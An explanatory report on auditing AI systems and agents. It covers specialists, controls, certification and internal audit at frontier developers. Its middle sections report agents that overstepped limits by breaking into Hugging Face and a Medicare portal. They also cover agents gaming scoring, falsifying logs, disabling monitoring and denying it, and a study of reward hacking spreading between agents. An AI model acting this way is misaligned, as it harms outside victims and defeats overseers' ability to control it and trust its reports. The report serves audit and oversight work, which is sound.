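Eighteen of the auditors Griffith interviewed said that specialists attach caveats to their conclusions. In these caveats, specialists may recommend a change to the client's process, list what the audit team still has to check, or express a reservation about an input. Some auditors find the caveats very useful, while others suspect that specialists write them to limit their own responsibility.

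Griffith tested how a caveat in a specialist's memo affected 78 senior auditors from three of the Big Four accounting firms. Each read a file on a company that valued its equity at $670 million, against a book value of $590 million, and therefore reported no loss on its goodwill. The valuation rested on five assumptions, all within a reasonable range but four at the optimistic end. Correcting any one made no important difference, but correcting three could push the value below $590 million. For some auditors, the memo ended with a caveat that both assumptions the specialist had tested were aggressive. The other auditors saw no caveat but could have worked this out from the same file.

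The auditors also rated the credibility of whoever prepared the valuation. Griffith split the auditors into two groups at the middle of those ratings and compared the share in each group who would recommend adjusting the valuation.

| Auditor's view of the preparer | With caveat | Without caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Less credible | 55% | 39% |
| More credible | 13% | 22% |

The caveat seems to have helped only auditors who were already suspicious, but with about 20 people in each group, the gap between 55 and 39 percent could easily be chance. The evidence is a little better for its effect on how likely auditors thought the valuation was to be fairly stated, which suspicious auditors rated 4.6 out of 10 with the caveat and 5.5 without. All four groups saw about the same amount of management bias, so the auditors who left the valuation alone had mostly noticed the problem. *When Do Auditors Use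 Specialists' Work to Improve Problem Representations* (Griffith, 2018) reports the same pattern in two experiments, probably including this one: the caveat improved judgments only when something else, such as higher risk, gave auditors a reason to use it.

This is worrying for anyone who relies on a machine learning specialist, because the specialist's caveats are often the most important part of the report. Suppose the contractor writes that her 60 attempts came from only six stories. Having so few stories raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 4.9 to roughly 24 percent, but an auditor who likes the chatbot's owner could cut the caveat as a technicality.

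A few rules would help and would take little effort to follow. The auditors should keep the contractor's signed report unedited and respond in writing to every caveat. The contractor should then check that the draft conclusion matches her findings. If it does not, she should be free to speak to the audit committee.

The research is only a partial guide to auditing machine learning. Financial auditors and valuation specialists share some knowledge of finance, so the knowledge gap between a purchasing auditor and a machine learning tester is probably wider. But some machine learning results are easier to check than a fair value, which has no single right answer. For example, anyone can see whether a reply contains a bank account number.

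### Do specialists make audits better?

*Use of specialists on audit engagements* (Hux, 2017) reviewed research on valuation, tax, IT and forensic specialists and found that their involvement was "sometimes (but not always)" linked to better audits. *Auditors' Use of In-House Specialists*, by Zimmerman, Barr-Pulliam and colleagues, used PCAOB inspection data from 2006 to 2018 and found that audits that used specialists more had more deficiencies, but their clients did not restate their accounts more often.

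Difficult audits need more specialists and give inspectors more to criticise, so specialists may not have caused those deficiencies. Zimmerman and colleagues also found signs that auditors used specialists more effectively when the client's board had accounting expertise. By analogy, a director who understands model testing might get more out of the contractor's report, though nobody appears to have studied this.

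### Staffing models

The ways to fill a skills gap differ in cost, but also in whether anyone is left who can judge the technical work.

| Model | Who can judge the technical work? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Train the generalists | Nobody, when it comes to test design | Skills fade between audits |
| Hire one specialist | Only the specialist, who cannot review herself | The capability leaves when she does |
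| Co-source (share the audit with an outside firm) | The firm's own reviewers | The firm wants next year's contract |
| Borrow a guest auditor from the data science team | The guest, if somebody else built the model | She goes back to the colleagues she audited |
| Mixed team | Specialists, with generalists checking records and business sense | Cost and misunderstandings |

Guest auditors, employees who join internal audit temporarily and then return to their departments, are the cheapest source of real expertise and the riskiest. The IIA warns about their objectivity. A data scientist who will soon return to her old team has little reason to report problems that would embarrass her manager. She should come from another division and have no involvement in the model. The chief audit executive, not her usual manager, should assess her work.

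Teams that combine auditors and specialists need more management than their supporters tend to acknowledge. Of the 28 auditors in Griffith's study, 22 reported problems coordinating with specialists and 17 reported problems caused by different perspectives. For example, specialists struggled to understand how auditors use materiality, so they spent time on differences too small to matter to the audit. A machine learning tester could similarly spend time on minor chatbot errors, such as spelling mistakes, that don't matter to the audit.

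An internal audit function of four or five people would probably do best to train one generalist to commission and question tests, and to buy the testing from outside. That auditor has to know the dozen ways a test can mislead but does not have to design one. ISA 620 requires roughly this level of understanding.

### Must the audit team mirror the development team?

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, sets a much higher standard. He told Krywko that an audit team's expertise should match the development team's role for role. If the audit team lacks one of the roles, he argued, "then that role can't be audited".

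Each specialist on a development team makes choices that other people rarely see. A data engineer at the manufacturer might drop every invoice with a missing date, and another data engineer would know to ask about it. Griffith's interviews also support Chiodo, because auditors who could not fully assess a specialist's work tended to either accept it or reshape it.

As a general rule, though, it requires too much. An auditor doesn't need to be able to do a developer's job to establish that the developer changed the model without approval or never tested it on small suppliers. If the developers had nobody who knew accounts payable, an audit team with the same roles would lack that knowledge too, and could miss that the refund field is always empty when an invoice arrives. For one invoice model with four developers, the audit team would also be about as large as the manufacturer's entire internal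 audit function.

Chiodo's rule works better as a checklist. The chief audit executive can list every role on the development team and write down who on the audit could challenge the technical decisions made in that role. If nobody could, she either pays for a few days of help or leaves those decisions out of her conclusion and tells the board she has done so.

### The AICPA and AIUC offering

Some accounting firms will soon sell a ready-made service that combines the work of auditors and testers. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) developed it with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The service pairs certification to AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents, with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accounting firm reports on a service company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. According to the Journal of Accountancy,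 the service is in a pilot phase and is expected to launch fully in early 2027.

An accounting firm carries out the SOC 2 examination and signs the report. For AIUC-1, the agent's vendor chooses an audit firm that AIUC has accredited. The audit firm collects the evidence and writes the report, while AIUC runs the technical tests. The tests use thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents and are repeated at least quarterly, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026).

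The combination has clear advantages over a management system certificate, because somebody tests the agent and keeps testing it. KPMG (2026) reported that one of its AI platforms went through more than 900 technical tests, including tests for false statements and for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. If 225 of those tests were independent injection attempts and all of them failed, the 95 percent upper limit on the success rate of similar attacks would be about 1.3 percent, an estimate that a review of policies could not produce.

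Independence is the weak point. The audit firm relies on AIUC for the part of the work that the firm is probably least able to judge, so it should check AIUC's competence and objectivity as it would any other specialist's. But AIUC wrote the standard and accredits the firm, which makes it awkward for the firm to criticise AIUC. According to the audit firm Schellman, AIUC's staff also carry out the first assessment of the client's gaps and are involved in addressing them. By contrast, an ISO 42001 certifier is not allowed to advise its clients on AI management.

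Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that if an evaluator helped design the controls it reviews, its objectivity "deserves scrutiny". She runs Schellman, which sells AIUC-1 audits, and praises the joint offering as a promising step. It is fair to apply her test to AIUC.

The vendor also chooses which agent to submit, so an internal auditor who receives one of these reports should check that it covers the agent her company uses. She should also find out when the latest quarterly test took place and who is responsible for the test results, as distinct from the controls.

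### Can AI tools do the specialist's work?

The manufacturer might buy an AI tool instead of hiring the contractor. A current model can write thousands of attempts to extract bank details, run them overnight, grade the replies and calculate the upper limit. Would such a tool let a generalist do a specialist's job?

In some fields, AI lets people work far outside their training. The Journal of Accountancy describes an accountant who used AI to solve a 40-year-old mathematical problem and sees an opportunity for accountants in assuring such work. But mathematics is a favourable case because a computer can check a formal proof line by line, whereas no program can confirm that test data represents next year's frauds.

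The tools vary in accuracy. Wang and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent on benchmarks, and only about half of its findings matched known faults. A generalist with 200 findings from such a tool has to work out which are real, and this takes the expertise that the tool was supposed to replace. Running the tool twice does not solve this, because a tool can be consistent but biased, as were the graders that Norman and colleagues (2026) found. A chief audit executive needs to know how generalists using a tool compare with specialists on the same audit, but neither study made that comparison.

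Until someone makes that comparison, the audit team has to validate the tool for itself. The IIA requires the chief audit executive to evaluate the internal audit function's technology regularly and to train auditors to use new tools effectively. The IIA does not set a test for a tool's accuracy, but the team can build one.

1. Plant known answers. The auditors write 50 replies that disclose bank details and mix them with 450 harmless ones. Suppose the tool catches 40 of the 50, and all ten misses are replies that confirm an account number the questioner typed in. A clean result from the tool is then no evidence about that kind of disclosure.
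2. Count the stories. If the tool builds 3,000 attempts from 12 stories, and results within a story have a correlation of 0.5, the attempts are worth about 24 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 12 percent, not 0.1 percent.
3. Find out which model the tool runs on. If it is the same one as the chatbot, the grader may share the chatbot's mistakes.
4. Record the tool's version and repeat the planted test whenever the vendor changes it.

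Auditors still need to make these checks when a vendor is certified. Fieldguide, which sells AI agents to audit firms, has AIUC-1 certification, ISO 42001 certification and a SOC 2 report, according to CPA Practice Advisor. These credentials can reasonably give a buyer some comfort about security and management, but they do not measure what share of bank-detail disclosures a tool would catch at the manufacturer.

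A generalist can do all four checks for the chatbot because she can recognize a disclosure. She could not validate a tool that chooses statistical methods or judges whether training data have leaked into a test, because she cannot plant faults she has never heard of. A specialist would have to prepare those faults, but only once for each kind of test, and the generalist can then rerun the same set before every audit.

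## What auditors can check in AI agents

Suppose the manufacturer uses an AI agent to handle held invoices, from querying them with suppliers to changing bank details and releasing payments. In a year, the agent handles about 1,000 of these invoices and makes 400 changes to bank details.

If the chatbot gives a supplier the wrong payment date, somebody may notice before acting on it, but when the agent enters the wrong account number, the payment software uses it that night. An agent's errors take effect in other systems, some of which belong to other companies.

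An agent also takes many steps to carry out one instruction, such as "clear this invoice". If it takes 40 steps, gets each one right 99 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get them all right only 67 percent of the time. Agents do correct some of their own mistakes, so the real figure may be higher. Even so, a high score on single steps is weak evidence that an agent will complete whole tasks correctly.

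Agents may also affect each other. The manufacturer's agent might read emails from a supplier's agent, or reuse a file that another of the company's agents left in a shared folder. Each agent may have passed its own tests without anyone testing them together.

Auditors can examine an agent's behaviour and its environment separately. Behaviour is what the agent tends to try, such as inventing an order number when it can't find one. The environment is everything that limits what the agent can complete: its accounts, network connections, payment limits and the people who approve its requests. Testing behaviour takes machine learning evaluation skills, but testing the environment is mostly IT auditing.

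### Nine controls and their evidence

US bank supervisors left AI agents out of SR 26-2, so auditors have few official procedures to use. An IT auditor will still recognise nearly all the checks in this table, and a generalist can do many of them.

| Control | Evidence | Can the auditor check every case? |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of agents and owners | The list of agents, compared with system accounts and software bills | Every account, but an agent using an employee's login may not show up |
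| Identities and credentials | Accounts and access keys, and who or what uses each | Yes |
| Least privilege (only the access the task needs) | Permissions granted, compared with permissions used | Yes |
| Approval points | Payments and changes, matched to approvals | Yes |
| Spending limits | Settings in the payment software, and payment totals | Every past payment |
| Complete logs | The agent's log, matched to records in the systems it acted on | Yes, if those systems keep their own records |
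| Change control over models and prompts | Versions in use, compared with approved versions | The company's own changes; a vendor's only if it discloses them |
| Tested stop procedures | The results of a drill | No, because a drill covers one occasion |
| Incident escalation | Alerts, followed through to a decision | Every alert, but not the incidents that raised none |

Agents make it easier to check whole populations because most of what they do leaves a computer record. Suppose three of the 400 changes to bank details went through without approval. An auditor who samples 60 changes has a 61 percent chance of missing all three, while a short script that matches every change to an approval will find them. Developers do this on a much larger scale, and one review by Anthropic covered 141,006 runs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. A full check has no sampling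 error, but it covers only past activity and only the rule that the script tests.

Some of the controls need more explanation.

- **Identities.** Each agent should have its own account. If five agents share one, the log cannot show which of them changed a supplier's details, and nobody can cut off one agent without cutting off the other four.
- **Least privilege.** The auditor can sign in to a test copy with the agent's credentials and try to delete a supplier. If the system lets her, it would let the agent, whatever the agent tends to do. This is re-performance, and it takes no knowledge of machine learning.
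- **Spending limits.** A limit on each payment is not enough. An agent that may pay £10,000 at a time and makes 300 payments overnight can spend £3 million, so there should also be a limit on the daily total.
- **Logs.** The auditor should start from the bank statement and trace each payment back to the agent's log, because starting from the log would never reveal what it leaves out. The company should store the log where the agent cannot edit it.
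- **Prompts.** A prompt here means the agent's standing instructions. Changing a sentence can alter its behaviour as much as a new software release would, so the company should approve and record prompt changes in the same way.
- **Stopping.** In a drill, the auditor asks the person on duty to stop the agent and times it. She also looks at whether every copy stopped and what happened to half-finished payments. A drill at three on a Sunday morning is more informative than one on a Tuesday afternoon.
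- **Escalation.** For every alert in the past quarter, the auditor finds out who looked at it, what they decided and whether they had the authority to stop the agent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

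### What a clean result leaves open

All nine controls could work while the agent misreads an instruction. For example, if a manager tells it to "clear the backlog before month end", it might release every held invoice under £10,000. Each payment would be within its permissions and limits, and the log would be complete. The auditor could find the error afterwards, but she could not have predicted from the controls in the table how the agent would interpret the instruction.

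Approval records have a similar weakness, because they show that a person clicked but not whether that person read the request carefully. The times can expose the worst cases, such as 40 changes approved in two minutes, but an approver who takes a minute over each one may be reading carefully or answering emails. The auditor can learn more by adding ten faulty requests to the queue, with the finance director's consent and a block on any resulting payment, and counting how many the approver rejects. Approvers who hear about the test will probably be more careful for a while, so the auditor should repeat it.

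Even a complete log of an agent's actions may show that it changed an account number but not why. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and developers use it to spot problems. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported that Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was "deeply worried" that this reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring. An auditor who finds nothing suspicious in an agent's written reasoning still can't be sure what drove its actions.

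### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in environments meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have attacked it mainly to learn how the software scored their tasks, so that they could cheat.

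OpenAI had warnings, which OpenAI lists in its technical report on the incident.

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using an internal software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
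- On 5 July, after the software store had crashed, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, made several repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced a breach, and connected the activity to the breach on 20 July.

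At least three ordinary controls failed. Many of the runs used the same credentials for the software store. Isolation depended on that store, which all the agents could reach. The people who received the alert of 27 June did not stop the run or tell the right leaders about the message board. An IT auditor could have found the shared credentials in June from a list of accounts. In the first days of July, any generalist could have traced that alert to the resulting decision and asked who had the authority to make it. OpenAI has since said that it will define which behaviours require escalation and clarify who may pause or end a run.

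The finding about credentials would not have been enough by itself. OpenAI removed the shared credentials from new runs during the repairs of 5 and 6 July, but within days agents had built another message board and found another way out, through a previously unknown flaw of a kind that an access review cannot find. The finding about escalation looks more valuable, though nobody can say that it would have prevented the attack. As with the London Whale, the relevant warnings are easy to pick out in hindsight.

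A generalist could also have asked what the agents were meant to do when they could not finish a task. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Any owner of an agent should be able to explain what it is meant to do when it cannot finish. At the manufacturer, some invoices have no matching order. The auditor can check that the agent can hand these to a person, that someone picks them up, and that the agent has not completed any of them itself.

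Only specialists could have found the unknown flaw or explained why agents attacked another company to pass a test. OpenAI's researchers reviewed training records and found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around their set-up, and that this behavior had become more common during one of the main model's training runs.

### What it took METR to investigate

Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data. Salaries would add to that cost, so most internal audit functions could not afford an investigation of this kind.

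METR's paid work answered seven questions, mainly about what the agents did, how they worked together and why. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. An internal auditor would start with questions close to the excluded ones. METR's report therefore does not provide assurance over OpenAI's controls.

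The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long or close to it, and used AI agents to do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They made errors that the researchers did not catch for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents in the transcripts. METR did not catch the reading agents lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

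Part of the work was ordinary auditing. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI gave them a much larger set. To test whether the larger set was complete, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant activity. Auditors use the same method when they trace deliveries back to purchase orders.

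The transcripts were not fully reliable either. In more than 7 percent of them, agents falsified some entries about their own actions. All the cases METR found were small, obvious trials, and the agents' reasoning suggests that the falsifications were meant to fool the scoring software rather than people. METR could not rule out subtler cases. This gives the manufacturer a good reason to check the agent's log against the bank's records, which the agent cannot edit.

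### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked another agent to research medical spending. This was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. In June 2026 it failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body, then broke into a portal of Medicare statistics and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reported that the portal held only aggregate figures and that the government said the agent had reached no personal information.

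OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review covering billions of runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address kept for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email a day and a half later, and it took nine days for the prime minister's office to hear. Fortune reported that an inquiry would look at why Australia's own security agencies had not detected the breach.

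Controls failed on both sides. At OpenAI, nothing stopped the agent from going beyond the public pages, nobody noticed for weeks, and the company took about another month to tell the victim. An ordinary audit could have checked beforehand whether OpenAI had a written deadline for notifying victims, a named person responsible for doing so and a way to find the right contact. In Canberra, an auditor could have sent a test report to the public inbox and timed the response.

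Restricting the agent's internet access is not simple, because an agent that researches medical spending needs to read public statistics. This was a public statistics site, so it might well have been on an approved list. Services Australia needed a penetration tester to find the portal's weakness in advance, and OpenAI needed people who could design a test with refusals in it to find out whether the agent would try to get around them.

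### The agents that weakened monitoring

In October OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had interfered with its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One agent turned off automatic alerts to the security team while working on a repair. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched a chat history, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. The other agent disconnected a program from the monitoring system while moving the program to a new set-up, then told the user it had not.

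An ordinary control audit had its best chance of finding a problem here. Auditors have long insisted that the person doing a job should not be able to turn off the alarm on it. Before any agent used its permission to change the monitoring, a list of the accounts with that permission would have shown that some belonged to agents. The company can also send a test alert every day and check that it arrives. Asking an agent what it did is not enough, as the second agent's denial shows.

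Auditors could not have predicted the misreading itself from any permission list. OpenAI has said publicly that it has no "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour and is developing tests for it, so specialists cannot yet establish the cause either.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* lists "universal monitoring" of agents' full records among the company's newer protections. An auditor can check whether the monitoring is universal by comparing the list of all runs with the list of monitored runs, but this comparison doesn't test whether the monitor detects problems. The monitoring takes a lot of extra computing, which The Next Web put at 20 percent.

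According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Anthropic and Meta have also reported agents escaping their test environments, and the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during security tests.

### How much behaviour varies

AI agents do not all behave alike, so a company cannot simply rely on somebody else's tests. Axios reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the 19 unauthorised actions in tests by the UK institute AISI, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in two. These counts are comparable only if the models took similar numbers of tests. Such figures also depend on detection. AISI uses an automated monitor to look for cheating and describes the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

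An agent's behaviour depends on its set-up as well as its model. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's commercial products. This is good news for customers, but a reassuring test result in one set-up is weak evidence about another.

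Agents also respond to what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents got programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail. They could respond honestly, by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test, which their instructions forbade.

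| What the agent had seen | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

The last row is a problem for anyone who relies on review, because agents that saw rejected cheats still copied them about a third of the time. The reviewer had approved only one of 172 cheats. Warnings from an honest agent worked better. With one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 did after one warning, and two did after two warnings. Warnings were much less effective once the record showed the cheat as accepted.

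Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11 percent of agents to 30 percent within three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the other agents. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

Models differed here too. Seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of its cases. But Vaid cites another team's finding that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so this result is a poor basis for choosing a vendor. Models from the same vendor also differed. After one accepted cheat, 96 percent of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated, against 58 percent of those running its GPT-5.6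 Terra. If the manufacturer swaps its agent's model for another from the same company, the auditor should treat the agent as new and untested. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. How often a first cheat arises and spreads in ordinary office work is unknown.

### Why approving agents one at a time may not be enough

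Suppose the manufacturer has 20 agents in finance. A contractor tests each one alone and finds that it breaks a rule on 7 percent of difficult tasks. The audit committee might accept that rate, expecting one or two violations whenever all 20 agents face such a task. If the violations are independent, there is a 77 percent chance of at least one. If one agent breaks the rule, the payment software accepts the result, and the other agents can see it, the rate for the group could be far above 7 percent. The individual tests, though accurate, would not show this increase because each agent was tested alone.

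In accounts payable, an error might start when an agent cannot find an order and makes up an order number in the right format. The software accepts the invoice because the field is no longer empty. Other agents that consult completed invoices for guidance then have an accepted example to follow.

Agents can also combine their permissions. Suppose one agent may change bank details but not release payments, and another has the reverse permissions. Each passes its own access review, but if the first can leave instructions that the second will follow, the company has lost the separation of duties it would require between two clerks.

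A generalist auditor can list every folder, ticket system and chat channel where one agent can read what another has written. At OpenAI, the software store belonged on such a list. She can review the combined permissions of agents that share a channel as if they belonged to one agent. She can also search all accepted work for broken rules and check that the company removes bad examples from what agents can read, since marking them as rejected may not be enough. The company should keep a copy of the removed examples for the auditors.

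Testing how the agents behave as a group requires a specialist, who would run them together in a test copy of the finance system, plant an accepted shortcut and count how many agents take it. The specialist would have to repeat the test with different tasks, because Vaid's two problems gave opposite results, and again when the company adds agents or changes a model. If nobody has done this, the auditor can report that each agent has its own account, owner and limits, and that the company tested each one alone, but should not include any conclusion about how the 20 behave together.

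## Internal audit and outside assessors at frontier AI developers

METR's researchers arrived at OpenAI only after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. An internal audit function would already have been inside the company while the warnings were coming in. Frontier developers employ more people who understand models than anyone else does, but it is much less clear whether anyone at these companies reviews the work of the people who check the models and reports to the board.

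### The case for an internal audit function

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, set out the main proposal in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). He argues that frontier AI developers should have an internal audit function that reports directly to the board, not to senior management. Directors are legally responsible for overseeing risk, but most of them work part-time and rely on what executives choose to tell them. Under his proposal, a chief risk officer would report to the board on how large the risks are, and a chief audit executive would advise it on how far to trust that report.

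The auditors would mostly look for ineffective risk management. They could examine how the company decides which dangerous capabilities to test for. They could sit in when researchers discuss the results, because the people who build a model often test it too and have reasons to play down a worrying score. They could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework, the published document in which a developer commits to pausing work if its safeguards fall behind its models' capabilities. A pause would be very expensive, so everyone involved has an incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. The evidence for this check comes from meetings, interviews and documents, which a generalist can assess.

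Schuett also wants internal audit to be a contact point for whistleblowers, though he admits this is not a typical role. If an engineer thinks a model is dangerous but their manager wants to release it anyway, the engineer could go to the auditors, who could tell the board without letting sensitive information leave the company.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit would annoy people and slow releases, perhaps by months if the auditors found serious flaws in a risk assessment. Senior managers find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent, so he thinks companies also need outside assessors. The benefits also depend on the individual auditors, and few people know both AI and internal audit, so he would train some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing.

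The evidence for the proposal comes from other industries, where studies link internal audit to stronger controls and less fraud. Schuett does not claim that auditors would have changed what happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when directors dismissed Sam Altman, who they reportedly felt had withheld information, and then had to resign. But the proposal doesn't need much evidence, because if directors must approve changes to a safety framework, as Anthropic's do, they should hear from somebody other than the people who want the changes.

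Two years later, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) described what such a team would need and sorted its audits into levels.

| Level | What auditors examine | Skills needed | How quickly the conclusion goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities, refusals, the validity of tests | Scarce AI safety specialists | Quickly |
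| System | Access, logging, monitoring, theft of models, incident response | Mostly those of IT and security auditors | Moderately |
| Governance | Board oversight, decisions to release or stop a model, escalation | Established governance audit methods | Slowly |

These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but they seem right. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days. On a yearly audit cycle, a company would release three more models before the auditors came back, and last year's test of a model's refusals would be of little use. However, a finding that nobody has clear authority to stop a test run stays true until somebody is given that authority. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive on the company's staff who brings in outside specialists, which leaves generalists with much of the work.

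### What the developers have, and what exchanges and the EU ask for

Schuett wrote that no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function, though he had only public information and last revised the article in 2024. The claim was too broad, because Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, both have internal auditors who answer to a board committee. Those auditors may not examine the safety of models, however, since internal audit has traditionally concentrated on finance. In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that assurance at frontier developers covered organisational controls or compliance with safety frameworks. Developers mostly paid for tests of particular models and for security certificates.

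Stock-exchange rules do not fill this gap. The New York Stock Exchange requires every listed company to have an internal audit function and gives newly listed companies a year to set one up. Nasdaq, where Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia trade, has no such rule. Neither exchange requires internal auditors to examine AI models, so a developer could comply with either exchange's rules even if its internal auditors had never examined a safety test.

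The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which many frontier developers have signed, comes closer to Schuett's proposal. Gomez and colleagues explain that commitment 8 requires a company to assign responsibility for assessing whether it manages systemic risk adequately. "Systemic risk" is the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The assessment covers how the company identifies, ranks, reduces and monitors these risks, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body.

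The code lets each company choose whether its own staff or an outside firm does the assessment. Like an ISO 42001 audit, the assessment could confirm that every required test took place without establishing whether the tests could detect the risk.

### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, while White House statements list xAI's parent company, SpaceX, instead of xAI. The signatories promised internal controls, an internal team to deal with risks, outside auditors or evaluators, and oversight by an independent board committee. The commitments are voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering turning them into binding regulation.

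The accord contained no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives those dates.

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| By 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| By 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
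| By 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| By 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls |
| By 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

Each company hires its auditor up to a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to apply. An auditor would find this order odd, because the criteria come first in an ordinary assurance engagement. A company could avoid the problem by hiring the auditor in December and settling the scope in February.

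The board committee has a similar problem. If it meets in late January, the standards will be a few days old at most. Directors can judge whether the controls look well designed, but they will have almost no records showing whether people follow them. The committee should schedule a second meeting for the summer. It should also give the external auditor a deadline, since the companies haven't agreed on one.

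### A monitoring team is different from internal audit

According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, each company promised an internal team and an external auditor "to monitor model safety". The planned controls are intended partly to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. This work is useful and, after the incidents of 2026, overdue. But monitoring models is a job for the first or second line. The team watches what models do, investigates alerts and may be able to stop a run.

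An internal audit function would examine the monitoring team. It would check whether the team would notice an agent using a message board, whether anyone acts on the team's alerts within the hour, and whether a product manager has ever talked the team out of a finding. OpenAI's failure in June was in how people responded to the alert. A monitoring team asked to review this would be assessing its own work.

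A company may well announce a new team as "internal audit" when it is not, so a director needs a way to check. The most useful test is whether the team has the power to pause a model or change a safeguard. If it does, it is itself a control and somebody else has to audit it. A director can also find out who appoints and removes the head of the team, and whether the board receives the team's reports before the chief executive edits them.

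The wording causes the same difficulty for the external auditor. A firm that monitors a developer's models every day becomes part of the developer's controls, so it will struggle to give an independent opinion on those controls. A developer that wants both monitoring and an independent opinion should buy them from different firms.

### Who qualifies as an assessor

The companies have promised to hire auditors, but Desai objects that the accord does not define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with work of very different quality. A developer could also buy a narrow review that leaves out its largest risks, then let customers mistake the favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system.

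Desai would require minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent quality checks. Her firm, Schellman, sells such assessments and certified Anthropic's management system. Stricter entry requirements would probably favor accredited firms like hers over small groups of researchers. Her objection is still correct, and she does not claim that accreditation is enough. She argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave while assurance firms understand controls and evidence, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess a whole AI system.

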